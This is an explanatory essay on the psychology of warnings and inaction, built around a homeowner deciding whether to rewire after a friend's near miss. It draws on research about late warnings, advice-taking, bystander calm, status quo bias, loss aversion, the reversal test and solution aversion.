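The homeowner's years without a fire are similarly weak evidence that his wiring is safe, because even a house that needs rewiring will probably go ten years without a fire. Ten years without a smouldering socket are stronger evidence, because sockets smoulder more often than houses burn, but few people would think to distinguish the two.

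### Habit or first impressions?

Barron and his co-authors considered two reasons a late warning might have less effect. One is *inertia*, the tendency to repeat past choices, which they relate to status quo bias. Participants warned late had spent 50 rounds mostly pressing the risky button and may have carried on out of habit. The other is *primacy*, the tendency to give more weight to information that comes first.

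To separate them, Barron and colleagues used 8,300 choices by 166 people to estimate how much each choice in the second half depended on the same person's previous five. Inertia was strong. A participant was about 67 percentage points more likely to press the risky button after pressing it five times in a row than after pressing the safe one five times in a row.

Even after allowing for recent choices, people warned late had a stronger underlying preference for the risky button, by about 7 points. Inertia magnifies this difference, because every extra risky press makes the next one more likely. In one version of the calculation, the difference grows from 7 points to 22 by round 75. Habits carried over from the first half account for 28 points of a 35-point gap in round 51, but their effect then fades to almost nothing. Averaged over the second half, primacy accounts for between 70 and 90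 percent of the effect, if that share includes the habits it creates.

This split depends on the assumption that habits show up in the last five choices. If pressing one button for 50 rounds creates a longer-lasting habit, the analysis would count part of that habit as primacy. The evidence that a late warning had less effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did.

In a fourth experiment, 60 participants spent the first half watching 50 pairs of results without making choices or winning money, and then played for real. This time the early warning had no significant advantage. Those who received it took the risk in 77 percent of their choices, more than the people warned early in any of the other experiments. The researchers concluded that an early warning works better only if it arrives when people are starting to make decisions. With 60 participants, the experiment could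 have missed a moderate difference, but the 77 percent suggests that merely watching a run of good outcomes can weaken a warning.

The homeowner's years without trouble are more like watching than choosing, because he doesn't think of plugging in the kettle every morning as a decision about his wiring. If the experiment is a guide, hearing the story ten years ago might not have helped much unless he was already making a decision about the house, such as whether to buy it or what to renovate.

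### Was the risk worth taking?

The late-warned participants were not being reckless, because the risky button paid an average of 11.5 cents a press even after allowing for the $15 losses. Anyone who wanted the highest average earnings should have pressed it every time. The experiments show that people with the same information chose differently because they had received it in a different order, so at least one group made a mistake, whatever the right choice was.

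To find out what people would choose with full information, the researchers gave 50 new participants a written description of both options. Some had to pick one option for all 100 plays, and 28 percent of them picked the risky one. Others could divide the plays as they liked, and they chose the risky option for 24 percent of the plays. Their caution is understandable, because 100 risky plays carry nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one loss, and a single loss would turn a $13 gain into a deficit of about $2.

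Barron and colleagues take this as a sign that early warnings bring people closer to the choices they would make with full information. But a written description may not be a neutral standard, because people often react more strongly to rare events when they read about them than when they learn about them by trial and error.

### Reading about a danger and living with it

People tend to give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience than when somebody describes them. Psychologists call this the *description-experience gap*. In a typical experiment, one group reads the possible outcomes and their probabilities. People in the other group are told neither, and sample each option as often as they like before making one choice that counts.

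One such choice is much like buying insurance. Participants in an early study could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the people who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned the odds by sampling. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig reproduce these results in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*.

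The meta-analysis covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky. It was also larger for rarer events.

The biggest cause of the gap was that people stopped sampling too soon. When one option was certain, the typical participant took 14 samples in all. If half of them came from the risky option, there was a 48 percent chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten. Someone who never sees the loss neglects it because he doesn't know about it, not because he weighs it badly. But Wulff and colleagues found that the gap persisted in experiments that almost eliminated sampling error, so missing information is only part of the explanation.

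Outside the laboratory, people's samples can be far too small to reveal a rare risk. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, consider a doctor who judges the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine only by what happens to her patients. If the vaccine causes a seizure in 2 children out of 10,000, she would have to give 23,024 injections to have a 99 percent chance of seeing one. A parent who reads about the seizures might worry about them too much, while the doctor might hardly think of them. The homeowner is in much the same position as the doctor, since almost nobody lives in one house long enough to learn from experience how often its wiring catches fire.

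A friend's story should help with this, because it tells him about an event he has never seen. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* reports that the gap for rare outcomes disappears when researchers tell people that outcomes they haven't seen are possible. But in the button game, participants who were warned late took more risk than those warned early, even though they knew that the loss was possible and how likely it was. So knowing that a danger exists may not be enough to undo the effect of a long run of safe experience.

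It isn't clear whether a friend's story works more like a description or an experience. Unlike the descriptions in the experiments, it gives only a single case and no probability. Hertwig and Wulff leave open how far *vicarious experience*, in which a person responds to what happens to somebody else, has the properties of personal experience. The homeowner may give the danger too much weight if he responds to the story as he would to a written warning, or too little if he treats it as one more observation alongside thousands of uneventful days.

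### Do late warnings always count for less?

Later experiments on the order of information have had mixed results. *Better early than never* reports three experiments with 1,037 participants, many more than Barron and colleagues had. As in their work, descriptions influenced choices more when they came before experience than after it.

Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2021), in *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, also found that descriptions affected people less after long experience, but only when participants saw just the results of their own choices. When they could also see what the other option would have paid, descriptions had more effect after long experience. This complicates the findings of Barron and colleagues, whose clearest results come from experiments in which participants saw both kinds of result.

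In *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, the researchers expected longer experience to make a warning less effective, but it made no difference, and the warnings sometimes led people to take more risk. One possible reason for the increase in risk-taking is that a precise warning can reassure someone who had feared worse. A person who already suspects that the risky button can cause a loss may be relieved to hear that the chance is only 1 in 1,000.

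So safe experience can weaken a warning, but it doesn't always do so, and researchers have not yet worked out exactly when it does.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits the idea. Barron and colleagues report that after the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest kind of warning for the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17 percent among first-time users but rose by 2 percent among repeat users. People are also less likely to respond to a product recall the longer they have owned the product. But repeat users of cisapride, unlike new patients, had reason to continue because they knew that the drug helped them and that they had tolerated it so far. Someone who ignores a recall of an old car may be planning to scrap it. As the researchers acknowledge, such comparisons can't separate the effect of experience from other differences between the groups.

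Familiarity may also stop people from noticing a warning. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, says that the more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey a warning about it. He describes this as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. He adds that how familiar a product feels is only loosely related to how much somebody has used it. The homeowner may feel he knows all about his wiring even though he has never looked behind a socket.

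### How far people move toward advice

Even without ten quiet years behind him, the homeowner might give his friend's view too little weight simply because it isn't his own. Psychologists study this by asking people for a numerical estimate, giving them somebody else's, and letting them revise. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

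If the homeowner thinks that 2 percent of old sockets smoulder in a year, his friend says 6 percent, and he revises his estimate to 3.2 percent, his weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean that he ignored her figure, and a weight of 1 would mean that he adopted it.

Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, cite a typical weight of only about 0.3 for another person's advice, compared with 0.5 if people simply averaged it with their own opinion. Averaging works well when two people are about equally well informed and make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this underweighting of advice egocentric discounting. They suggested that people find their own opinions more convincing because they know the reasons for them but not the reasons for an adviser's.

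A larger analysis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combines 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32 percent of the way toward the advice when researchers had described the adviser in ways that suggested low quality, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. They gave better advisers more weight, but still gave poor ones a lot and good ones less than half.

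These averages may describe few individuals. Many people either keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's rather than compromise, so an average of 30 percent could come from three people in ten accepting the advice completely and seven ignoring it.

A discount of this size could decide what the homeowner does. The friend's near miss should raise his estimate of the yearly risk from 0.40 to 0.65 percent. If he moved only 30 or 37 percent of the way, he would put the loss avoided by rewiring at about $4,760 or $4,940 and decline to pay $5,000. At 48 percent, he would put it at about $5,220 and rewire. These figures are only illustrative, because his friend told him a story and gave no estimate of the risk. Her story may also not be comparable to advice. People discount others' opinions partly because they have their own, but the homeowner has no competing account of what happened in her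 living room.

People give more weight to advisers they trust, so he may listen to a friend more than to a stranger, especially if he knows that she is careful and doesn't exaggerate. But because they are close, he also knows that she plugs three heaters into one socket, and he may trust her as a friend while doubting her judgment about wiring. In the meta-analysis, information about the adviser's quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. This may suggest that friendship matters mainly because it helps him assess her judgment, although the experiments were not designed to compare friends with strangers.

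### When friends' misfortunes change behaviour

People sometimes act on what happens to their friends. *Social interactions and households' flood insurance decisions* (Hu, 2022) found that American households bought between 1 and 5 percent more flood insurance when friends who lived far away experienced flooding or a campaign to promote flood insurance. Because these friends lived far away, their floods did not reach the households' own streets or change the local danger, which makes it easier to attribute the purchases to the friendship.

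The effect is real but small. In a place that would otherwise have bought 1,000 policies, it amounts to between 10 and 50 more.

Box-Couillard (2022) found a similar pattern after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, using data on Facebook friendships between American counties. The more closely a county was connected to the flooded areas, the more insurance its residents bought. Over three years, these connections led to an estimated 250,000 extra policies in flooded counties and 81,000 in counties that had not flooded. Xu, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that they found no evidence that homeowners overreacted by buying too much insurance.

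These households may have learned little about their own risk. A flood in Houston is weak evidence about a river in Ohio, so under the decision rule it should seldom change what an Ohio household will pay for cover. The flood may instead have drawn people's attention to a risk they had never thought about. *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take‐Up* (Veigel, 2026) describes friends both passing on information and drawing attention to the danger. If they mainly draw attention, a friend's story can lead somebody to a sensible decision even when it contains little evidence, because it prompts him to do a calculation he should have done years before.

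Friends' experience also affected behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior*, used Facebook data to compare people who lived in the same areas and were otherwise similar. Those with friends in places with worse outbreaks reduced their movements more. According to an earlier version of the paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in friends' exposure, which is a fairly ordinary difference between two people, raised the chance of staying home on a given day in March 2020 by 1.2 percentage points. People whose friends were more exposed were also more likely to post in support of social distancing, which suggests that their beliefs had changed too.

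Staying at home is unpleasant and flood insurance is expensive, so these studies are evidence against the idea that friends' troubles never move people to make a sacrifice. They also record what large numbers of people actually did, which the laboratory experiments can't. But the friends in these studies had suffered floods or lived amid outbreaks, and none of the studies isolates the effect of a friend's near miss.

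A friend's ruined kitchen is clearly a loss, but someone who hears about a friend's scorched socket has to decide whether she nearly lost her house or was never in much danger. In the hurricane experiments by Dillon and her co-authors, people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard about none. Friends' near misses might therefore make people less likely to buy flood insurance, even though friends' floods make them more likely to buy it.

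Researchers could test this with the kind of data that Box-Couillard used. After a hurricane turned away from an area it was forecast to hit, they would compare people with friends in that area to similar people whose friends live elsewhere. If those with friends in the area bought less insurance afterward, the laboratory finding would hold for real friends and real money.

### Calm neighbours and false alarms

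The homeowner will probably also look at what other people are doing. If none of his neighbours has rewired, he may conclude that the danger can't be serious.

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) showed how strong this influence can be. The experimenters let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two confederates of the experimenters who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in 38 percent of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been about 98 percent.

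A bystander's calm is useful evidence if he has looked into the danger and found it harmless. In the groups of three, however, nobody knew more than anyone else, and each may have taken the others' hesitation as a sign that there was nothing to worry about. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fischer and colleagues found that bystanders discourage people less when an emergency is clearly dangerous. Old wiring is not clearly dangerous, so other people's calm may influence the homeowner more. But he has months to decide and can ask his neighbours what they know, while the students had a few minutes and mostly kept quiet.

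He also can't infer much from a neighbour who simply hasn't rewired, since the neighbour may never have thought about it.

The friend's record also matters, because rewiring is worth the cost only if her story has more than a 39 percent chance of being right. Her warning would still be worth acting on if half of her past warnings about her house had proved groundless, but not if three-quarters had.

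Research on weather warnings is mixed on how much false alarms matter. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect among hurricane evacuees. But Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. This may be because people have days before a hurricane to check the forecast and talk to their families, but only minutes before a tornado, when they have little to go on except how much they trust the siren.

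A near miss is easy to mistake for a false alarm because nothing burns down in either case. If the friend had smelled smoke and traced it to a neighbour's barbecue, that would have been a false alarm, and the homeowner would have learned nothing about sockets. But her socket was smouldering, and if he remembers the incident only as another time she worried and nothing happened, he will trust her less the next time she calls, even though she was right.

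## Why do people keep things as they are after a warning?

Suppose the homeowner believes his friend, works out that rewiring is worth more than $5,000, and still leaves the old wires in the walls. He may be showing status quo bias, an excessive preference for keeping things as they are. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first controlled experiments on it. Those experiments tested only whether people favour an option because they already have it, and none of the participants had received a warning.

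### One choice in several wordings

The researchers gave 486 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. One question asked how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, a great-uncle had left cash, and the students could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the other versions, much of the money was already in one of the four, and the students read that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. In the neutral version, 32 percent of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent when much of the money was already in them and 21 percent when it was in something else.

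Other questions produced larger swings. Among students who imagined working at a college on the East Coast, 80 percent chose to stay there rather than move to one on the West Coast. Among those who imagined working at the West Coast college, only 21 percent chose the East Coast one. Some groups had only about 20 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall pattern is clear. Of 66 options, 46 were most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral wording and least popular as an alternative to the status quo. By chance, only about 11 would have followed that order.

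Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share.

If half of people would choose an option in the neutral wording, about 59 percent would therefore choose it when it is the status quo and 41 percent when it is the alternative. The equations would hold if about one person in six kept whatever they had and everyone else chose on the merits, but they would also hold if everyone felt a slight pull toward the status quo.

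If 60 percent of people building a house would pay an extra $5,000 for safer wiring, the second equation predicts that about 50 percent of people with old wiring would pay the same to replace it. A bias of this size would stop some people from acting, but it couldn't explain why a whole street ignored a warning. The researchers expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have lived with an arrangement for years and may not notice that they have a decision to make.

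In those questions, the researchers chose the status quo. They also tested whether students would stick to their own earlier choices. Students leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years, with different economic forecasts and no cost for switching. In the clearest version, 87 percent of those who began with a good forecast leased a large fleet, compared with 66 percent of those who got the good forecast after a bad one. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect.

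### Health plans, pensions and power cuts

Harvard University employees could choose among eight health plans in 1986, but only about 3 or 4 percent switched in a typical year. They may have liked their plans rather than been biased toward keeping them, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees who had enrolled before 1980 with new employees of similar ages, who had no old plan to keep. Among people aged 32 to 41, 33 percent of the long-standing employees had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 12 percent of the new employees. Among people aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50 and 25 percent.

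Some of this difference was probably sensible, since a person who has seen the same doctor for ten years has more to lose from changing plans than a newcomer does. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their doctor, 466 members of the traditional plan moved to it in one year.

The pension data are weaker evidence. Every year, college teachers in the TIAA-CREF scheme could change how they divided future contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, yet only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so. But new and long-standing members of the same age mostly chose similar divisions, so the data show little sign of bias.

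*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers that comes closer to the homeowner's position because it concerns something people had at home. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with very reliable power, 60.2 percent preferred the service they had, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group received. In that other group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one. The difference seems too large to explain by need alone, although households with frequent power cuts may have bought torches and generators and so needed reliable power less.

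### Which results held up?

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two online experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and checked that participants understood each scenario. They estimated that, because the original groups were so small, the average comparison had only a 57 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size reported.

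The bias appeared again in three scenarios: dividing a road-safety budget, investing an inheritance and choosing a college job. It was strongest for the budget. In the investment scenario, people chose most options more often when those options were the status quo, but several of the differences were not statistically significant.

The fourth scenario, about the colour of a new car, did not replicate convincingly. In the first experiment, no colour was significantly more popular as the status quo than as an alternative. In the second, red and tan were significantly more popular as the status quo, but silver was slightly less popular.

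Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. The buyer in the story could change the colour by asking the dealer, and he knew exactly what he would get. He had held the status quo for only two days, and had accepted it because the dealer had nothing else. Most people also know which colours they like. The experiments didn't vary these features separately, so they can't show which ones mattered.

The homeowner's decision has almost none of these features. Rewiring is expensive and disruptive, he can't see the benefit, and he has no strong feelings about cables. If the suggestions are right, the bias is strong in situations like his. But people in such situations can also have good reasons to keep things as they are, so we can't tell from his inaction alone whether the bias or good reasons explain it.

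### Does he weigh losses too heavily?

Many economists attribute status quo bias to *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The homeowner may see the $5,000 as a loss and the extra safety as a gain. If he gives losses twice as much weight, he will rewire only if it saves him an expected $10,000. The yearly risk at which he would act then rises from 0.5 to 1 percent.

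But a fire is a loss too. If his friend's story makes him picture his own living room burned, he sees losses whether he acts or not, and doubling the weight of them all doesn't change which is larger. Loss aversion therefore predicts that he will respond more to "you could lose the house" than to "your house could be safer".

Even then, he may prefer to gamble, because the $5,000 is a certain loss and the fire is only a possible one. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by how many people would die, 78 percent preferred a one-third chance of saving everybody to the certainty of 400 deaths. When the same programmes were described by how many would be saved, only 28 percent took the gamble.

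Loss aversion can't fully explain status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions that didn't mention gains or losses, including those about car colours and the road-safety budget. The car-colour result is now doubtful, but the budget question produced the strongest effect in the replication. Gal argued in 2006 that people who have no clear preference leave things alone, and that researchers had mistaken this inertia for loss aversion. He and Rucker later disputed that losses generally outweigh equal gains. Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion is real but varies with the person and the circumstances. If Gal is right about inertia, telling the homeowner what he could lose may do less good than helping him decide what he wants.

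### Is he afraid of making things worse?

People also expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it by doing something new. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby at home during a 15-minute errand. They take the baby in the car instead, although the drive is arguably about ten times as dangerous. The parents would feel far more guilt if the baby died in a fire at home than if it died in a crash.

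The homeowner might similarly imagine hiring an electrician who damages a wall or leaves a loose connection. But his friend's story also gives him a reason to regret doing nothing, because after a fire he would remember that she had told him. People tend to regret a change less when they had a good reason for it, as Inman and Zeelenberg found in 2002 with consumers who switched products after a bad experience. If people avoid a change because they expect to regret it, a specific, believable warning should reduce the regret they expect.

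*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could also kill. Someone who only wanted a child to live should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many participants demanded a considerably safer one.

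Later studies disagree about this bias. Connolly and Reb argued in 2003 that the vaccination questionnaires had flaws, and found little sign of the bias with their own. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found that people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Much of that research concerns moral judgments about other people, so it is only indirect evidence about what people will do to their own houses.

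Doing nothing usually preserves the status quo, which makes omission bias hard to distinguish from status quo bias. In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron separated the two by using cases in which inaction led to change. Participants still tended to prefer inaction. Suppose the homeowner's insurer plans to rewire his house and send him the bill unless he objects. Status quo bias would lead him to object, while omission bias would lead him to let the work go ahead. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that the two biases operate independently, so a person could have either or both.

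### Is it just too much trouble?

A simpler explanation is that acting on a warning takes effort. The homeowner has to find an electrician, compare quotes, move the furniture and understand enough about wiring to know what he is buying. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that analysing a decision also takes effort, so people may sensibly do it once and keep their original choice until something important changes. A warning is such a change, so it should prompt them to analyse the decision again.

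If people don't act on a warning because acting takes effort, giving them the phone number of a good electrician who is available soon may help more than telling them a more frightening story.

He may also assume, often reasonably, that somebody chose the present wiring for a good reason. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the budget scenario may have produced the strongest bias because participants assumed many people had already scrutinised the existing budget.

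But many arrangements have no such history. The West German government once had to relocate a small town to make way for a mine, and its planners offered the residents dozens of layouts for the new town. According to Samuelson and Zeckhauser, the residents picked one extraordinarily like the winding layout of the old town, which nobody had designed. In the pension survey, only one in three members thought their original division of contributions had been an informed choice. The homeowner's cables may be there because they were the cheapest the builder could get. If he is relying on the builder's judgment, he should change his mind if he learns that price was the reason, or that the danger was discovered only after the builder had finished.

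### When waiting makes sense

Some reasons for leaving the wiring alone involve no bias, such as the disruption and the possible danger of the work itself. Once the homeowner has heard his friend's story, rewiring is worth about $1,540 more than it costs, assuming it adds no danger. A 1-in-130 chance that botched work would burn the house down would cancel that advantage. A qualified electrician is surely safer than that, but some remedies, such as a major operation to prevent an unlikely illness, carry risks at least that large.

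Waiting can also be valuable if he expects to learn something. Suppose he thinks there is a 35 percent chance that his house has the same fault as his friend's, and he will find out for free in a year. Rewiring now would cost about $110 more than it is worth. If he waits and learns that the house has the fault, rewiring will protect him for the remaining four years before he sells and be worth about $230 more than it costs. Because there is a 35 percent chance of this, the option to wait is worth about $80 today. A $200 inspection now would be better, since it is worth about $340 more than its price.

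If he expects to learn nothing by waiting, waiting only prolongs his exposure to the risk. At a yearly risk of 0.65 percent, each year of delay costs him about $1,310 in expected losses. After two years, only three remain before he sells, and rewiring would avoid about $3,920 in expected losses, less than the $5,000 it costs. Doing nothing is now the right choice because he delayed, but he may conclude that it was right all along.

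Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring the status quo can sometimes be fully rational. He considers the view that people may reasonably favour existing valuable things over equally good replacements. Someone could hold this view about original plasterwork that an electrician would have to cut through, but is unlikely to hold it about the cables behind the plaster.

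### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for telling bias from good reasons. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, we can ask him whether changing it in the opposite direction would also do so. If he says yes, he has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If he can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

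They developed the test for debates about enhancing human intelligence. Many people think that a safe method of raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences, but few of them would want to lower everyone's intelligence. They must therefore believe that the current level is about right. Only a few of the many possible levels can be better than the levels just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one of those few, unless something had put it there.

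People sometimes have a good reason to keep things as they are. The present state may already be about right, as evolution has probably made the size of the human heart. Even when it isn't ideal, changing it can be more trouble than it is worth, as might be true of moving the United States to the metric system. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might be pointless, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the current height. The possible losses from a change may also be much greater than the possible gains.

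Their *double reversal test* is meant to answer such replies. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe treatment would raise it just enough to compensate. Most people would want the treatment. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Few people would want to add more poison to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise now, it would apparently have been good to raise it by the same amount without the poison. Any difficulties in adjusting to higher intelligence would arise in both cases, so they can't justify treating them differently.

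The double test is less useful when the remedy is expensive. By the time the poison disappears, people have already paid for the treatment, and keeping it costs nothing. Somebody who spent $5,000 on new wiring to offset the damage from mice chewing the cables would naturally keep it after the mice had gone, but that doesn't show the wiring would have been worth $5,000 without them. To find out, he would have to ask whether he'd give it up for a full refund.

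Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they believe. Bostrom and Ord present the test as a way to challenge people to justify their views, and accept that it won't always favour change.

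### Would he take $5,000 to have the old wiring back?

Bostrom and Ord define the test for a quantity that can go up or down by degrees, but the homeowner is choosing between two kinds of wiring. With only two options, it would not be surprising if the present one were better. He can still try a similar test by swapping the starting point and asking whether, if his house already had safe wiring, he would accept $5,000 to have the suspect wiring put back.

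If he wouldn't, he seems to value the safe wiring at more than $5,000 when he has it and less than $5,000 when he doesn't. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias*, describe an economist who behaved like this with wine. He had bought some Bordeaux for $10 a bottle, and when the auction price reached $200, he would neither sell a bottle nor buy another.

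The homeowner's two refusals may not show bias, because either change would put him through a week of building work. Suppose the extra safety is worth *v* to him and he would pay *d* to avoid that week. He should then refuse to rewire if *v* is less than $5,000 + *d*, and refuse to have the old wiring back if *v* is more than $5,000 − *d*. If *v* is $6,540 and *d* is $2,000, both refusals are reasonable. He can remove this complication by imagining that builders will have the walls open anyway while he is on holiday.

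Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried something similar with office buildings. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move to another building, with the new landlord paying all moving expenses. Those in the older building would give up an average of 10.1 percent of the higher rent to move to the newer, more convenient one, while those in the newer building wanted a 22.4 percent reduction to move to the older one. Moving is still somewhat inconvenient when the landlord pays for it, but a difference this large is hard to explain without some preference for staying put.

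The homeowner's wealth matters too. Suppose he has $10,000 in the bank.

| Question | If he refuses | If he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $5,000 to rewire? | Suspect wiring and $10,000 | Safe wiring and $5,000 |
| Take $5,000 to have the old wiring back? | Safe wiring and $10,000 | Suspect wiring and $15,000 |
| The same offer, but starting with $5,000 | Safe wiring and $5,000 | Suspect wiring and $10,000 |

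In the second row, he is better off from the start, because he has both the safe wiring and his full savings. A person who needs $10,000 in reserve could therefore refuse both of the first two offers without contradicting himself. In the third row, he chooses between the same two outcomes as in the first, so this difference is gone. If there is no disruption and he cares only about how he ends up, he can't reasonably refuse both the first and third offers.

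He might still object to taking money to put his family in danger, or wonder why anyone would offer it. A better question may be whether he would pay $5,000 to stop the old wiring from coming back. That choice has the same two outcomes as the first row but doesn't ask him to make his house more dangerous.

Even when two answers are clearly inconsistent, we can't tell from the answers alone which is wrong. After he hears his friend's story, rewiring would avoid an expected loss of about $6,540, so his mistake is refusing to rewire. But if he also knows that 29 similar homes had no trouble, rewiring would avoid an expected loss of only about $4,170. He is then right to keep the old wiring, and would be wrong to turn down $5,000 to go back to it.

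Consistent answers aren't necessarily right, either. A man who thinks his friend made up the story about the smouldering socket would refuse to rewire and would also accept the old wiring in exchange for $5,000, so he would pass the test however dangerous the wiring was.

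## Does a costly or stressful remedy make a warning harder to believe?

The homeowner believed his friend until an electrician quoted him $5,000, and now he suspects she exaggerated. The price is a good reason to hesitate over the work, but it isn't evidence about her socket or his wiring. The decision rule already compares the danger with the cost of removing it, so if he also lowers his estimate of the danger because the work is expensive, he counts the expense twice.

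This matters even if he would have turned the work down anyway, because he might at least buy a smoke alarm if he still believed in the danger.

Surveys can't easily show whether people make this mistake. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Doubters may see no need for the policy, but as the researchers point out, people who dislike the policy may have come to doubt the problem. Better tests give everyone the same evidence of a danger and vary only the remedy or what is at stake. The experiments that do this don't involve friends or near misses, so they show how people treat unwelcome warnings in general.

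### Doubting the problem because of the solution

*Solution aversion* means doubting that a problem exists because its proposed solution is unwelcome. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested the idea in *Solution Aversion* with four studies, three of them about the environment. In the best-known experiment, participants read about climate change and one of two kinds of solution, then said whether they agreed with scientists' forecast of how much the world would warm. According to IFLScience, 22 percent of Republicans agreed when the solution was taxation or government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

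The fourth study tested for the same reaction on the other side of American politics. Participants who supported gun control were more sceptical about violent crime when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

The gap of 33 percentage points is large, but the researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. Some Republicans may also have rejected the forecast to express opposition to regulation, without having changed their minds about the climate. These participants disliked the remedy for political reasons, while the homeowner faces a $5,000 quote from an electrician, so the result is only indirect evidence about how he will react.

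During the COVID-19 pandemic, other researchers ran a similar experiment on 438 Americans, a little under half of whom were Republicans. Each participant watched a one-minute video that emphasised either strict government policies or market competition as the way to deal with the disease. Both videos ended by projecting 280,000 American deaths by the end of 2020 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for each case.

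Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government one, while liberals' estimates did not differ significantly between the two. But the video's effect depended on participants' ideology only in the estimates for a country that followed the guidelines, and on their support for free markets only in the estimates for a country that ignored them. If solution aversion were a strong and general reaction, both measures should have mattered in both cases.

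Kahan and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, tested the effect of a remedy that sceptics might like. They gave 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England the same information about climate science, but told some of them that geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention to cool the planet, could supplement cuts in emissions. Those participants disagreed less along cultural lines about whether the science was valid. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization*, argues that the experiment did not reduce polarisation. Even if it did, that wouldn't by itself show that a welcome remedy made the danger more believable, because polarisation can also fall when believers become less sure.

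### Declining to find out

The homeowner can believe his friend and still avoid an unwelcome conclusion by not having his own wiring inspected. *Information avoidance* means choosing not to learn something available and relevant, even when learning it is free. *Information Avoidance*, by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, gives the examples of investors who don't look at their portfolios when the stock market is down, and people at risk of a disease who decline a free test that should help them make better decisions.

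Howell and Shepperd (2013), in *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance*, tested whether an unpleasant remedy makes people more likely to avoid learning their risk. They told students about a fictitious enzyme deficiency and had them fill in a questionnaire from which a computer could supposedly calculate their lifetime risk. Students could then see the result or decline it, but were warned that anyone who saw a high-risk result would be legally obliged to have a proper test within two weeks. The researchers varied how unpleasant the test or the treatment would be.

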